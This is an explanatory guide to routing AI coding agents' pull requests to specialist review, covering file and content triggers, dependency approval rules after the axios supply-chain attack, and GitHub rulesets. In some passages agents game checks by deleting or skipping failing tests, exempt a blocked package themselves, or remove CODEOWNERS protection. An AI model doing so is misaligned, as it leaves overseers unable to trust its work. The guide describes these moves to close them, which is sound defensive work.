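Teams should base the list of files that trigger specialist review on the files they have. Soualhi and Suleiman examined over 368,000 file paths before writing their rules, which they applied in a fixed order. They first counted CI workflows and container files as infrastructure, wherever they were. They then set test files aside before looking at scripts in folders such as "tools", so that test scripts wouldn't count as infrastructure. They also separated edited files from files that were only deleted. A review trigger should treat both alike, because deleting the workflow that runs a security scan removes the scan. For the same reason,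 it should check both the old and new locations of a moved file.

Even a careful list misses authentication logic that sits outside the expected folders. Many applications check logins in middleware, shared code that handles each request before the page-specific code runs. In DryRun's test, the agents wrote authentication middleware correctly for ordinary requests, but in every final version of the game they had failed to connect it to the WebSockets, the lasting connections over which a browser and a server exchange messages. A pattern for the authentication folder would match the pull request that added the middleware, but it might not match the one that added an unprotected connection.

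Route definitions cause the same difficulty. They link each web address to the code that answers it, and many projects attach the login check there. If the shop's agent adds an address for exporting orders without the check, the diff contains one ordinary-looking new line in a file that developers edit every week. Configuration is a third case, since session length may be set in a general settings file, a few lines below the shop's currency.

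Configuration changes may also get less attention than they deserve. Siddiq and colleagues found that security-related pull requests about configuration or compliance closed after a median of 0.86 hours, compared with 9.95 hours for those that added a security feature. Some of the quick ones were surely simple, but a single configuration line can switch off a security protection.

Adding every route and settings file to the list would help but would cause many false alarms. Changing the application is often better. The shop can have its server refuse any request from someone who isn't logged in, and list the few public addresses in one exceptions file. If an agent forgets to add an access check to a new page, strangers won't be able to open it, and somebody will notice. Making the page public requires editing the exceptions file, and a path trigger can send that edit to a specialist reviewer.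 A CI test can also list every route and connection type and fail if any has neither an access rule nor an exception.

This still leaves a wrong access rule undetected. A properly logged-in customer might be able to export someone else's orders, and only a reviewer who knows which data each user should see is likely to catch the mistake.

### Content, size and missing tests

A content trigger examines the changed lines instead of the file's location. The simplest kind searches them for calls to the project's security functions, such as those that check a permission, issue a token or hash a password. It should search both added and removed lines, because deleting a permission check is at least as dangerous as writing a bad one. This catches changes to these calls anywhere in the repository if someone keeps the list of function names up to date, but it misses cases where the agent should have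 added a check and didn't.

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, goes further. It can follow a customer's input through several functions and find that it reaches a database command unchecked. This makes it useful for finding injection flaws, but it is worse at finding permission flaws. *ABSENTIA* (2026) explains why: "Broken access control has no flow to trace". The flaw is that a person can reach a record they shouldn't, and the code that allows this may look normal. DryRun makes a similar argument against scanners that match patterns, but it sells an alternative to them.

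A language model can read code that no fixed rule covers, but *Suspected Until Inspected* describes models giving different answers from one run to the next or after someone renames a variable. Code that only looks like a permission check can also mislead a model. In one example, a model asked to find authorisation flaws reported none, and when asked whether the code restricted deletion, it cited a condition in the code. An organisation could reasonably let a model add a specialist to a pull request, but it shouldn't let a model remove a specialist that a path trigger called in.

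The code in a change is a better trigger for specialist review than its title or description. Siddiq and colleagues found that agents frequently add or extend authentication as part of a larger feature without presenting the change as security work, and the thirty-day session is one such change.

Size is easy to measure, and large changes are harder to review, but size is a poor way to identify security-related pull requests. In the same study, these touched an average of 30.3 files, compared with 15.4 for the others. But a trigger that called in a specialist whenever the description was longer than 69 words, the study's threshold for its largest third, would have flagged 9,611 of the 31,284 closed pull requests and caught 852 of the 1,130 that concerned security. Specialists would have had to open about eleven pull requests for each relevant one and would still have missed a quarter of the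 relevant ones. Even these figures overstate how well the trigger works, since a longer description has more room for the keywords the researchers searched for. A limit on changed lines may do better, but it would miss a one-number edit that lengthened the shop's sessions. Size triggers are better used to make the initiator split a large pull request, or to add a second general reviewer.

The type of task can also guide the choice of reviewer. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found that 3.45% of agents' file changes in Python projects could break other code that relied on the changed part, compared with 7.40% of people's. But agents had the higher rates in maintenance work, at 6.72% versus 4.36% for refactoring (reorganising code without meaning to alter what it does) and 9.35% versus 4.95% for routine chores. The data and the task labels again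 came from AIDev. It makes sense to call in the owner of the affected code when an agent refactors it, since compatibility is seldom a question for the security team.

Removing or weakening tests should be its own trigger for specialist review. When an agent's change fails a test, the agent can make the status check pass by fixing the code, but also by deleting the test, marking it to be skipped or loosening the expected result. A program can compare the number of tests that ran before and after the change, and look for deleted test files, new skip markers and lower coverage requirements. Many removals are legitimate, such as when the team drops a feature, so the reviewer should be someone who knows what the test protected. For sign-in tests, that means the security team.

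### Measuring a trigger on past changes

An organisation can test a trigger on its own past pull requests before using it to hold up new ones. It first defines a relevant change, for example "alters how the software identifies a user or decides how long a session lasts". Someone who knows the code then sorts the past pull requests by that definition, without seeing which ones the trigger would flag. Running the trigger's file patterns over the same pull requests shows which relevant changes it misses and which irrelevant ones it flags.

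Suppose the shop sorts 1,000 past pull requests and finds that 60 altered authentication logic. Its patterns flag 150, including 45 of the 60. Recall is the share of relevant changes that the trigger catches, here 45 out of 60, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are relevant, here 45 out of 150, or 30%. Specialists would have read 105 pull requests that didn't need them, and 15 that did need them would have received only ordinary review.

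Precision is easy to measure because someone only has to read the flagged changes. Siddiq and colleagues did this for their keywords and found that 49.8% of the matches were relevant. Every match for "CVE" (the prefix of official vulnerability numbers), "vulnerability" and "encryption" was relevant, compared with between 13% and 37% of matches for "patch", "compliance" and "token". But nobody read the roughly 31,000 pull requests without a match, so the keywords' recall is unknown.

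Sampling the unflagged changes easily misleads. In the shop's example, 15 of the 850 unflagged pull requests are relevant. A random sample of 100 would contain one or two of them on average, but about one time in seven it would contain none, and the shop would estimate recall at 100%. If the sample contained four, the shop would estimate 34 missed changes and a recall of only 57%. Sorting all 1,000 pull requests is safer if the shop has time, and most will take only a glance. Otherwise, it can oversample the likely places, such as pull requests that touched routes, middleware or settings, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

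The team can also test the trigger on past security faults that reached customers. For each fault, they can find the pull request that introduced it and check whether the trigger would have flagged that pull request. There will be too few faults to calculate a rate, but each miss reveals a gap the team can close.

The shop should also adjust its patterns using only the older 500 pull requests, then test them on the newer 500 to see whether they work on changes nobody had in mind. It should measure agent and human pull requests separately, since agents may put new code in places where the team's developers wouldn't. It needs to repeat the exercise when the team reorganises its folders, because a pattern for a folder that no longer exists matches nothing and produces no error.

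### Trading missed changes against false alarms

Broadening a trigger usually raises recall and lowers precision. In the invented example, the shop could protect only the sign-in folder, keep its current patterns, or add routes, middleware and general settings.

| Files covered | Pull requests flagged | Relevant changes caught, out of 60 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in folder only | 50 | 30 | 50% | 60% |
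| Present patterns | 150 | 45 | 75% | 30% |
| Present patterns plus routes, middleware and settings | 330 | 57 | 95% | 17% |

The differences between rows are more useful than the percentages. Moving from the first row to the second requires 100 more specialist reviews and catches 15 more changes, or about seven reviews for each. The next step requires 180 more reviews to catch another 12 changes, or 15 reviews for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a review takes and how much harm a missed fault would do. Fifteen reviews per catch may be justified for the shop's sign-in code, where one mistake could expose every account, but they clearly aren't for a page that displays opening hours.

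The two AIDev studies show this tradeoff. Rabbi and colleagues used a stricter search that counted a general word such as "fix" only near a security term, and 64% of its matches were relevant. Siddiq and colleagues used a looser search that was less precise but found almost twice as many relevant pull requests. The comparison is rough because the two teams also judged relevance differently.

A trigger with high recall can still let risky changes through if its precision is low. If four out of five requests turn out to be harmless, specialists may start approving all of them at a glance, including the risky ones. Precision therefore matters for keeping reviews careful as well as for saving specialists' time.

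Before broadening its patterns, the shop should read the 15 changes they missed, as well as the false alarms. If ten of the missed changes involve the same middleware file, one new pattern would raise recall from 75% to 92% and add few false alarms. If most of the false alarms come from a settings file that mixes session lengths with currencies and colours, the shop can move the session settings into a separate file and protect only that one.

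Where the remaining choice is hard, the type of review can depend on which files changed. CI workflows and cryptographic code change rarely in most projects, so requiring a specialist for every edit adds little work. Routes change often, so the shop could call in the security team only when a route file changes and the diff also adds a public address or removes a permission check. A developer with some security training could quickly check the other route changes and refer the ones that need an expert.

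## When should a new dependency require extra approval?

The agent that lengthened the online shop's sessions also added one line to the manifest. A path trigger can request a review whenever that file changes, but the diff looks much the same whether the agent updated a package the shop has used for years or installed one that nobody there has heard of. The approvals should depend on what code the line adds to the software, and the manifest shows only part of that.

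### What one line can install

Most of the direct dependencies listed in the manifest need other packages, called transitive dependencies, which no one at the shop chose. The package manager, a program such as npm for JavaScript, works out the whole set and downloads it from a public registry.

The manifest usually gives a range of acceptable versions for each direct dependency, while the lockfile records the exact version of everything installed. Version numbers normally take the form major.minor.patch, as in 1.14.1. By convention, a patch release fixes bugs, a minor release adds features, and a major release may break code that uses the package. If the manifest accepts any version 1 release from 1.14.0 onwards, someone can refresh the lockfile and get 1.14.1 without editing the manifest.

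Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, counted direct and transitive dependencies in 50 popular projects from each of ten package ecosystems. The npm projects averaged 30.9 direct dependencies and 52.8 transitive ones. Projects in Maven, a Java ecosystem, averaged 5.4 direct dependencies and 74.9 transitive ones, so on average their manifests named about one in fifteen of the packages they installed. The counts varied too much between projects to predict how many dependencies the shop's next package will bring. The lockfile would list them, but a single new package can add hundreds of lines there, and GitHub normally keeps a lockfile's diff folded until the reader opens it.

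Some packages also have an install script, which runs as soon as the package manager installs the package. Many of these scripts are legitimate, such as those that compile part of the package for the computer it is on. GitHub explains that attackers use install scripts to steal credentials immediately instead of waiting for an application to run the package's code.

Install scripts are a particular problem with agents because they often run before a reviewer opens the diff. The agent installs a package while it works, and CI installs it again to run the tests. Withholding approval keeps the package out of production, but its script has already run on those machines.

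The package manager's settings have to protect those machines. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm 12 and later don't run dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them. The manifest lists the allowed packages, so permission for a new script appears as a change in the pull request. Version 12 also blocks packages that come directly from a Git repository or a web address unless someone allows them. Teams on older versions have to turn on these protections themselves.

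### How often agents change dependencies

Two studies of the AIDev pull requests seem to disagree about how often agents make such changes. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined all 33,596 agent pull requests in the curated dataset and 6,618 by people. They counted every manifest edit that added, removed or updated a package in seven ecosystems. The agent pull requests contained 53,277 such changes, of which 45% were additions, 29.5% removals and 25.5% version updates.

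The researchers then checked each added or updated version against a public vulnerability database, counting only vulnerabilities disclosed before the pull request. Agents chose a vulnerable version in 924 of 37,574 cases (2.46%) and people in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%). A fixed version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83% of the people's.

The agents' choices were harder to fix. Reaching a safe version required a new major version in 36.8% of cases, compared with 12.9% for people. Agents seem to have more often picked a version from an old major line that no longer received fixes. That is easy to correct before merging, but a later major upgrade may mean rewriting code the team has built on the package.

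Across all the edits, agents removed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, whereas people removed 1,975 and introduced 659. Some of that gap may come from differences in their tasks, which the study didn't match. For example, a developer assigned to clear security warnings will remove many vulnerabilities. Large pull requests could also have affected the percentages, because one that sets up a new project can contain dozens of dependency changes.

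Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, counted pull requests instead of edits. Of the 26,760 agent pull requests in the dataset's four most common language groups, 345 (1.3%) added at least one new package to a manifest, excluding lockfiles. The rate was 6.1% for C#, 2.8% for Python, 0.2% for Go, and 0.1% for TypeScript and JavaScript. The 345 pull requests added 2,128 packages in total, an average of about six each, and many of the packages were for testing.

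These definitions account for much of the contrast between 53,277 and 1.3%. A pull request that updates ten packages and removes five counts as fifteen changes in the first study and none in the second. But the definitions don't explain the whole contrast, because the first study has roughly 24,000 additions alone, more than eleven times the second study's total. The 6,836 pull requests excluded from the second study could make up that difference only if they averaged more than three additions each.

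Neither paper explains the gap. The first method may have counted some version changes as an addition plus a removal. The second may have missed some additions, since it found a new package in just nine of 7,480 TypeScript or JavaScript pull requests. An organisation should therefore count how many of its own pull requests add a dependency before estimating the work a rule would create.

A specialist could review every agent pull request that adds a package, despite the uncertainty about how common they are. If the shop merges 200 agent pull requests a month, a rate of 1.3% means two or three to review, and a rate ten times higher means 26. The vulnerability figures support a different safeguard, which is to check every added or updated version automatically. This should include versions chosen by people, because their 1.64% vulnerability rate is too high to exempt them.

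### Package names that models invent

A language model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker registers the name and publishes malware under it, a developer or agent that follows the recommendation installs the malware. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names, using models released up to mid-2024. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that 5.2% of package mentions by commercial models referred to packages that did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

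Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented names, about the same rate as the better commercial models two years earlier. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, was now in the same range at 4.8%. Earlier versions of the paper reported higher figures because they counted some correct names as invented.

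Small models that run on a developer's own computer may still do worse. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a detection program checked 823 package names from such models and flagged 179 as invented. Half of those had no entry in PyPI, the main Python registry. The other half existed, but the program flagged them for suspicious details. One was "skimage", the name programmers use in code for a library that PyPI lists as "scikit-image".

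People seem to register few of the package names that models invent. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. People registered the 104 names that had accidentally been public during that time no more often than the rest, though the sample was too small to reveal anything but a large effect. Old malware may be the greater concern, since at least 23 names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had removed.

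These rates come from models answering a question once, without tools, and Churilov tested no agents. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can look for the right one, so invented names that nobody has registered should seldom reach a pull request with passing tests. But if an attacker has registered the name, the package installs without an error, so the fact that a package exists should give an approver little reassurance. It is more useful to check that the intended library's official documentation links to that exact name.

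### What an approver could have seen in the axios attack

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests, with more than 100 million downloads a week according to Datadog Security Labs. On 31 March 2026, an attacker who had taken over the lead maintainer's npm account published two malicious versions of it.

*Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the maintainer's timeline of the attack. The attacker first published a package, plain-crypto-js, on 30 March. At 00:21 UTC the next day, axios 1.14.1 appeared with plain-crypto-js as a new dependency, and a malicious update to an older line of axios followed about forty minutes later. Outsiders noticed at around 01:00, and npm removed both versions at 03:15. Anyone who installed axios 1.14.1 in those three hours also got plain-crypto-js, whose install script fetched a program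 that gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

Suppose the shop's agent had opened a pull request that night to update axios from 1.14.0 to 1.14.1. In the manifest, a reviewer would have seen one digit change. The lockfile contained more evidence, because, as Safety's *Axios NPM package has been compromised and is installing malware* points out, it listed plain-crypto-js by name. A patch release that brings in a new package deserves a question, and the answers were available:

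- The new package was less than 24 hours old when the malicious axios appeared, and it had an install script, according to SafeDep's *axios Compromised*.
- Nothing in axios used it. The security company Endor Labs searched all 86 files of the release and found no call to it.
- The release had no counterpart on the project's GitHub page, which Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, suggests as a general warning sign.

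Other checks would have misled a careful person. The new package copied its author's name and repository address from crypto-js, a well-known library. The attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete the first reports of the attack. The malware cleaned up after itself, and the United Nations University warns that the package's folder looked harmless afterwards and that npm's audit command would not reveal the compromise. No approver could have seen from the pull request that someone had stolen the maintainer's account.

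A reviewer with ten minutes probably would not have opened the lockfile, looked up the new package's age and searched axios for calls to it. A program can check the age and the install script in seconds, every time. The check has to run before installation. A colleague reviewing the pull request the next morning might have rejected it, but the install script would have run on the agent's machine hours earlier.

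### What dependency review tools find and miss

A dependency review tool compares the manifest and lockfile before and after a change and lists every package version the change would add. It looks up each one in an advisory database, which lists known vulnerabilities and sometimes known malware. It also reports each package's licence. Some licences require a company that distributes software containing the package to publish its own source code, so most tools accept a list of permitted licences. The tool's result can serve as a required status check.

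Such a tool would have found nearly all of the 924 vulnerable choices in the study by Singla and colleagues, who identified them by the same method. Most had a patched version available, so after a failed check the agent could usually have fixed the problem without a specialist.

An advisory check can't catch malware that nobody has reported yet. In the year to May 2026, GitHub added more than 6,500 advisories about malicious npm packages to its database, roughly 18 a day, and each of those packages was available for some time before its advisory. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) describes eight malicious packages that passed 40,000 downloads while advisories did not cover some of the threats. An advisory check also can't show whether the shop needs a package or whether the agent picked the intended one.

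With a minimum release age, the package manager or update tool ignores any version younger than a set number of days, which gives others time to find malware in it first. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 well-known attacks between 2018 and 2026 that found a delay could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. In September 2025, for example, npm removed malicious versions of the popular packages chalk and debug after about two hours.

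Even if everybody waits three days before using a new release, much of the malware should still be discovered on time, because security companies run automated scanners over new releases without waiting for anyone to use them in production. Malware that is discovered only through its victims would be found three days later.

Since July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited three days after a package release before proposing the update, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). It still proposes security updates immediately. This delay covers only the pull requests that Dependabot opens. When a coding agent runs an install command, the package manager's own setting applies. The blogger Stéphane Robert reports that pnpm, an alternative to npm, has waited 24 hours by default since April 2026, whereas npm has offered a delay since February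 but leaves it off by default. A team that relies on Dependabot's setting may therefore have no delay for the packages its agents add.

There is little evidence yet on the best length for a delay. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had adopted Dependabot's delay by the end of April 2026, before it became the default. Of the settings with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. The study did not measure whether the delays prevent attacks, leaving that to later work.

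A delay of a few days won't stop a patient attacker. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the eight packages with 40,000 downloads belonged to a campaign that had been running since August 2023. GitHub itself says a delay does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

Blocking install scripts has a similar limit because malicious code can run later, when an application uses the package. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports on one such package, which needed no install script and had millions of recorded downloads.

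Provenance, a signed record of which repository and build process produced a package, catches only some attacks. Endor Labs noted that legitimate axios 1.x releases came from an automated GitHub workflow, while the attacker had published 1.14.1 by hand. A check for that difference would have flagged the release. But six weeks later, attackers took over the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and published malicious versions of 42 packages through it. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that the malicious versions carried valid provenance because TanStack's own process had built them.

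All these checks need to cover transitive packages too, meaning the packages that a new dependency itself requires. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a February 2026 commit, co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Opus, that added a package to a cryptocurrency trading program. The package contained no malicious code, but it required another that stole secrets. The attackers had maintained the clean package since about September 2025, so checking its age would not have flagged it. Pezo works for ReversingLabs, which sells package scanning, but teams can follow the advice to examine what a package requires without buying a scanner.

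### A graded rule

The table gives a rule for a team like the shop's, assuming that the initiator counts as the author and that every pull request needs one colleague's approval. A dependency reviewer is someone the organisation has chosen to vet packages. If a pull request fits several rows, the strictest one applies.

| Change | Automatic checks | Human approvals besides the initiator |
|---|---|---|
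| Patch update of a package already in use | No known vulnerability; same licence; at least three days old; no new package in the lockfile | One colleague |
| New minor or major version of a known package | As above, but at least seven days old; full test run | One colleague, who for a major version should know the code that uses the package |
| New direct package, or a new transitive package that comes with an update | No known vulnerability or malware record; permitted licence; at least seven days old; list of everything else it installs | One colleague and a dependency reviewer |
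| New package with an install script, or one published in the past seven days | As above; scripts stay off; the merge stays blocked until the package is old enough or someone grants an exception | One colleague, a dependency reviewer and the security team |
| Lockfile change without a manifest change | Both files agree; every download comes from an approved registry; the checks above for each changed version | One colleague if only versions changed; otherwise the approvals for a new package |

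The waiting times are a judgement. The three-day wait follows Dependabot's default, and seven days is the most common choice in the study by Tanaka and colleagues. New packages get the longer wait because a team can usually do without one for a week but may want a patch sooner.

Patch updates get only ordinary review because they are frequent and often fix problems. But publishers choose their own version numbers, and an attacker can label any release a patch, so the first row also requires that the lockfile contain no new package. The malicious axios release would have failed that condition and the age limit, and the install script in plain-crypto-js would have brought in the security team.

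Urgent security fixes need to be able to skip the waiting period. If an advisory lists the new version as the fix, a dependency reviewer can confirm this and grant an exception the same day. npm lets a project exempt named packages from its release-age setting. Changes to the file that holds the exemptions should also require a dependency reviewer's approval, because otherwise an agent blocked by the delay could exempt the package itself.

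A lockfile can change without the manifest for good reasons, such as when a developer refreshes transitive packages within the ranges the manifest allows. But few people read these diffs, and an edited lockfile can point to a different version or download address from the one a reviewer would expect from the manifest. CI should install with a command that fails when the two files don't match, such as "npm ci", and a separate check should reject download addresses outside the approved registry.

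A ruleset can assign a team to the manifest and lockfile by path, but a program has to compare both versions of the lockfile to tell which row applies. The program should list the new packages in a comment, with their ages, licences and scripts, so that the human approvers don't have to look them up. AI reviewers are a poor substitute because some skip dependency files altogether.

### Applying the rule to the thirty-day session

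Suppose the agent's pull request adds one line to the shop's manifest and six packages to its lockfile. The direct package has existed for two years, its chosen version is forty days old, its licence is on the permitted list, and it has no known vulnerabilities. Four of the five transitive packages raise no concerns either. The fifth has an install script, and its version was released two days ago.

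The one-line edit looks like an ordinary new package, but the fifth transitive package moves the pull request to the fourth row. The program fails its status check, which blocks the merge, and requests a colleague, a dependency reviewer and the security team. The security team would have been called in anyway because the diff touches the sign-in file. Since the shop uses npm 12, the script hasn't run on the agent's machine or in CI. (If the shop had also set npm's release-age limit to seven days, the agent would have received an older version, or an error if none fitted.)

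The dependency reviewer first asks why the shop needs the package. The initiator didn't ask for it and doesn't know. The reviewer finds that the session library already in the manifest has a setting for session length. Singla and colleagues propose testing agents on this kind of decision, using tasks that agents should solve with a package the project already has. Checking an advisory database could not have revealed this issue, because the new package has no known problems.

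The initiator tells the agent to use the existing setting. The agent's next commit removes the new line and the six lockfile entries and changes one number in the session settings. The new commit cancels any approval already given, and the program runs again. With no dependency changes left, the pull request needs approval only from a colleague and the security team, who can now consider whether thirty days is a safe session length.

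If the shop had needed the package, the dependency reviewer could have met the age limit by asking for a three-month-old version of the fifth transitive package. A security engineer would still need to read the install script, check whether the package works without it, and add the script to the allowed list only if the package doesn't. That permission would appear as another line in the manifest in the same pull request, where the other two approvers could see it.

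## How does a branch ruleset enforce the required approvals?

The online shop requires the security team to approve changes to sign-in code and a dependency reviewer to approve new packages. An administrator can have GitHub enforce both requirements by adding a branch ruleset to the repository. Each time someone tries to merge a pull request, GitHub checks which rules apply and whether the pull request meets them.

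### How GitHub decides whether a pull request can merge

A ruleset applies to a merge if the base branch, which is the branch that the merge would change, matches a name or pattern on the ruleset's include list and none on its exclude list. According to GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository*, an asterisk in a pattern stands for any characters except a slash. The pattern "releases/\*" therefore covers the branch releases/2026 but not releases/2026/october. To cover both, the administrator has to write "releases/\*\*/\*".

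A ruleset can also target whichever branch is the repository's default, but this is risky if a different branch reaches customers. *Repository Rulesets*, the documentation of a group of related software projects, forbids the option because the default branch in those projects is "develop", so the ruleset would leave "main" unprotected without any warning.

The ruleset must also be active. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, a disabled ruleset stays in the settings but is not enforced. Another edition of the page adds an Evaluate status, which records actions that would have broken a rule without blocking them. If the shop's plan includes Evaluate, running the new rules in that mode for a couple of weeks would show how many pull requests they would hold up.

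Several rulesets can apply to one branch. A repository can have up to 75 of its own, and an organisation on a Team or Enterprise plan can have another 75 that cover many repositories. GitHub applies all their rules together, and where two rulesets set the same rule differently, the stricter version applies. GitHub combines rulesets with branch protection rules, its older mechanism, in the same way, although only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch. In GitHub's example, a ruleset requires signed commits and three reviews, while a branch protection rule requires a linear history and two reviews. The branch then requires signed commits, a linear history and three reviews.

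An organisation-wide ruleset can set a minimum that individual repositories can raise but not lower. A strict ruleset will also keep blocking merges after everyone has forgotten it. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rules* describes a request that developers can use to find such a ruleset. The request returns every active rule for a branch, whether the rule comes from the repository or the organisation.

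GitHub compares the combined rules with the pull request. Depending on the settings, it blocks the merge if any of these is true:

- Too few people with write access to the repository have approved the pull request.
- A required team hasn't given its approvals.
- A reviewer has asked for changes and hasn't approved since, unless someone has dismissed that review.
- A comment thread is still unresolved.
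- A required status check or security scan hasn't passed.
- Another open pull request from the same commit has a pending or rejected review.

The last condition makes it harder to escape a rejection by opening a second pull request with the same code.

### The required reviewer rule

In March 2018, GitHub's *Require multiple reviewers for pull requests* announced that administrators could require more than one approval on a protected branch. The required number applies to every pull request, whichever files it changes. In November 2025, GitHub released a preview of the required reviewer rule, which requires approvals from a named team when a pull request changes specified files. The rule became generally available in February 2026. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* gives, as one example, requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication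 files.

According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, the rule lets an administrator name up to 15 teams, each with its own file patterns and required number of approvals, from 0 to 10. If the number is zero, GitHub adds the team to the pull request but doesn't wait for its approval, which suits a team that wants to know about a change without delaying it. A team member's approval counts only if the team has at least write permission for the repository.

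The order of the patterns matters. A pattern that starts with an exclamation mark exempts files that an earlier pattern matched, and a later pattern can include them again. If the shop lists its sign-in folder and then exempts the folder's translations, correcting a French label won't require the security team's approval. It will if the exemption comes first, because the later pattern for the whole folder also covers the translations.

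GitHub added these exemptions between the preview and the general release. Main Branch, a newsletter by a GitHub employee, illustrates them with a rule that requires two security approvals for the "auth" folder but exempts the folder's tests. The shop shouldn't copy that exemption, because its security team needs to see any change that weakens the sign-in tests.

GitHub's documentation gives two different syntaxes for the patterns. According to the guide, patterns follow the format of a .gitignore file, which tells Git which files to leave out of a repository, while the API reference specifies fnmatch syntax. In a .gitignore file, "\*.sql" matches database scripts in any folder. Under fnmatch, as GitHub applies it to branch names, an asterisk doesn't match a slash, so "\*.sql" might match only scripts in the top folder. Patterns such as "\*\*/\*.sql" and "src/auth/\*\*/\*" match files in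 subfolders under either syntax, but the administrator should still test them with a harmless pull request.

Users who tried the preview reported other limits in GitHub's feedback thread, *Preview Feedback*. One needed 26 patterns for a reviewer, but the maximum was 15. Another wanted the rule to accept an approval from either of two teams, which it couldn't do. Some couldn't select subteams, or teams whose access came from the organisation rather than directly from the repository. GitHub may have removed some of these limits since. Where they remain, an administrator can create a team containing the members of both acceptable teams, or put the extra patterns in a second ruleset that names the same reviewers.

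Rulesets work in public repositories on GitHub's free plans, and in public and private repositories on the Pro, Team and Enterprise Cloud plans. But the required reviewer rule doesn't work in a repository that belongs to a personal account, which has no teams. Main Branch lists the rule for Team, Enterprise Cloud and Enterprise Server, the edition that organisations run on their own machines. An organisation on the free plan should check that the rule appears in its settings before relying on it.

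### How CODEOWNERS differs

GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (July 2017) announced an earlier way to bring in specialist reviewers. A file named CODEOWNERS lists file patterns, each followed by the people or teams responsible. When a pull request changes a matching file, GitHub requests a review from its owners, and a ruleset or branch protection rule can make the merge wait for an owner's approval.

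An approval from any one owner is enough. If the CODEOWNERS line for the shop's sign-in folder names both the security team and the lead developer, the lead developer can approve a change alone. If it names only the security team, any one member can approve it. In *Allow only specific people or team to approve a PR*, a user named mantzas wanted three members of the owning team to approve each change, and was told that CODEOWNERS couldn't require more than one. The required reviewer rule can require approvals from several members of a team.

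CODEOWNERS and the required reviewer rule also treat overlapping patterns differently. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the last matching line in CODEOWNERS determines who owns a file. Suppose the shop assigns its sign-in folder to the security team and, on a later line, assigns all JSON files to the web team. A JSON file of session settings in the sign-in folder then belongs to the web team alone. With the required reviewer rule, each team has its own list of patterns, so the same file would need approval from both. CODEOWNERS can still require several approvals when a pull request changes files with different owners. A user in the thread *CODEOWNER Required Reviews* found that this was why his pull request needed approval from two people.

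The CODEOWNERS file needs an owner because it is an ordinary file in the repository, which a pull request can change. GitHub uses the copy on the base branch, so a pull request that deletes the security team's line still needs the security team's approval for any sign-in files it changes. After the merge, the deletion applies to every later pull request. If nobody owns the CODEOWNERS file, deleting the line requires only the ordinary approvals, and an agent could do it while tidying up the repository.

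GitHub advises keeping the CODEOWNERS file in the .github folder and assigning an owner to the file or the whole folder. GitHub checks that folder before the top folder or docs and uses the first copy it finds, so a copy added elsewhere can't replace the protected one.

Mistakes in the file can also remove protection. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax, and it assigns no owner if the line names a team that doesn't exist or lacks write access. The file's page in the repository shows syntax errors, and the API can list them, so a CI check can fail if there are any.

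GitHub presents the required reviewer rule as an addition to CODEOWNERS. A CODEOWNERS file can name individuals as well as teams, and it can request optional reviews. The shop could use CODEOWNERS to find someone who knows each part of the code and use the ruleset to enforce required approvals.

### Changes made after an approval

GitHub stores the state of the diff at each approval. The setting that dismisses stale approvals cancels an approval if the diff later changes, even if the change comes from clicking "Update branch" or from a related pull request that merged first. This stops anyone from adding unreviewed code to a pull request that others have already approved.

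Dismissal can waste reviewers' time. If two security engineers approve the thirty-day session and the agent then corrects a spelling mistake in the same diff, both have to approve again. It is therefore better to request specialist reviews after the agent has finished and the initiator has read the result.

A separate setting requires approval from an authorised reviewer other than the last person who pushed code to the pull request. Without it, a reviewer who finds a fault in a colleague's change could push a correction and then give the only approval, and nobody else would have read the correction.

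GitHub suggests this setting as a compromise for pull requests with many reviewers, because it keeps earlier approvals in place. It works poorly for specialist review. If the agent edits the sign-in file after two security engineers have approved, their approvals still count, and a web developer could approve the latest push. The pull request could then merge without any security engineer having seen the final code. GitHub considers dismissing earlier approvals safer for anyone worried about unapproved content in approved pull requests. The shop should turn on both settings, since they prevent different failures.

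Neither setting removes the need for a second general approval when an app is the author, because the app made the last push and so the initiator's approval can satisfy the rule.

With either setting on, GitHub also rejects a merge commit that someone creates on their own computer and pushes to the main branch, unless its contents exactly match the merge GitHub would have produced. This keeps extra edits from entering the branch inside the merge.

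### Who may dismiss a review

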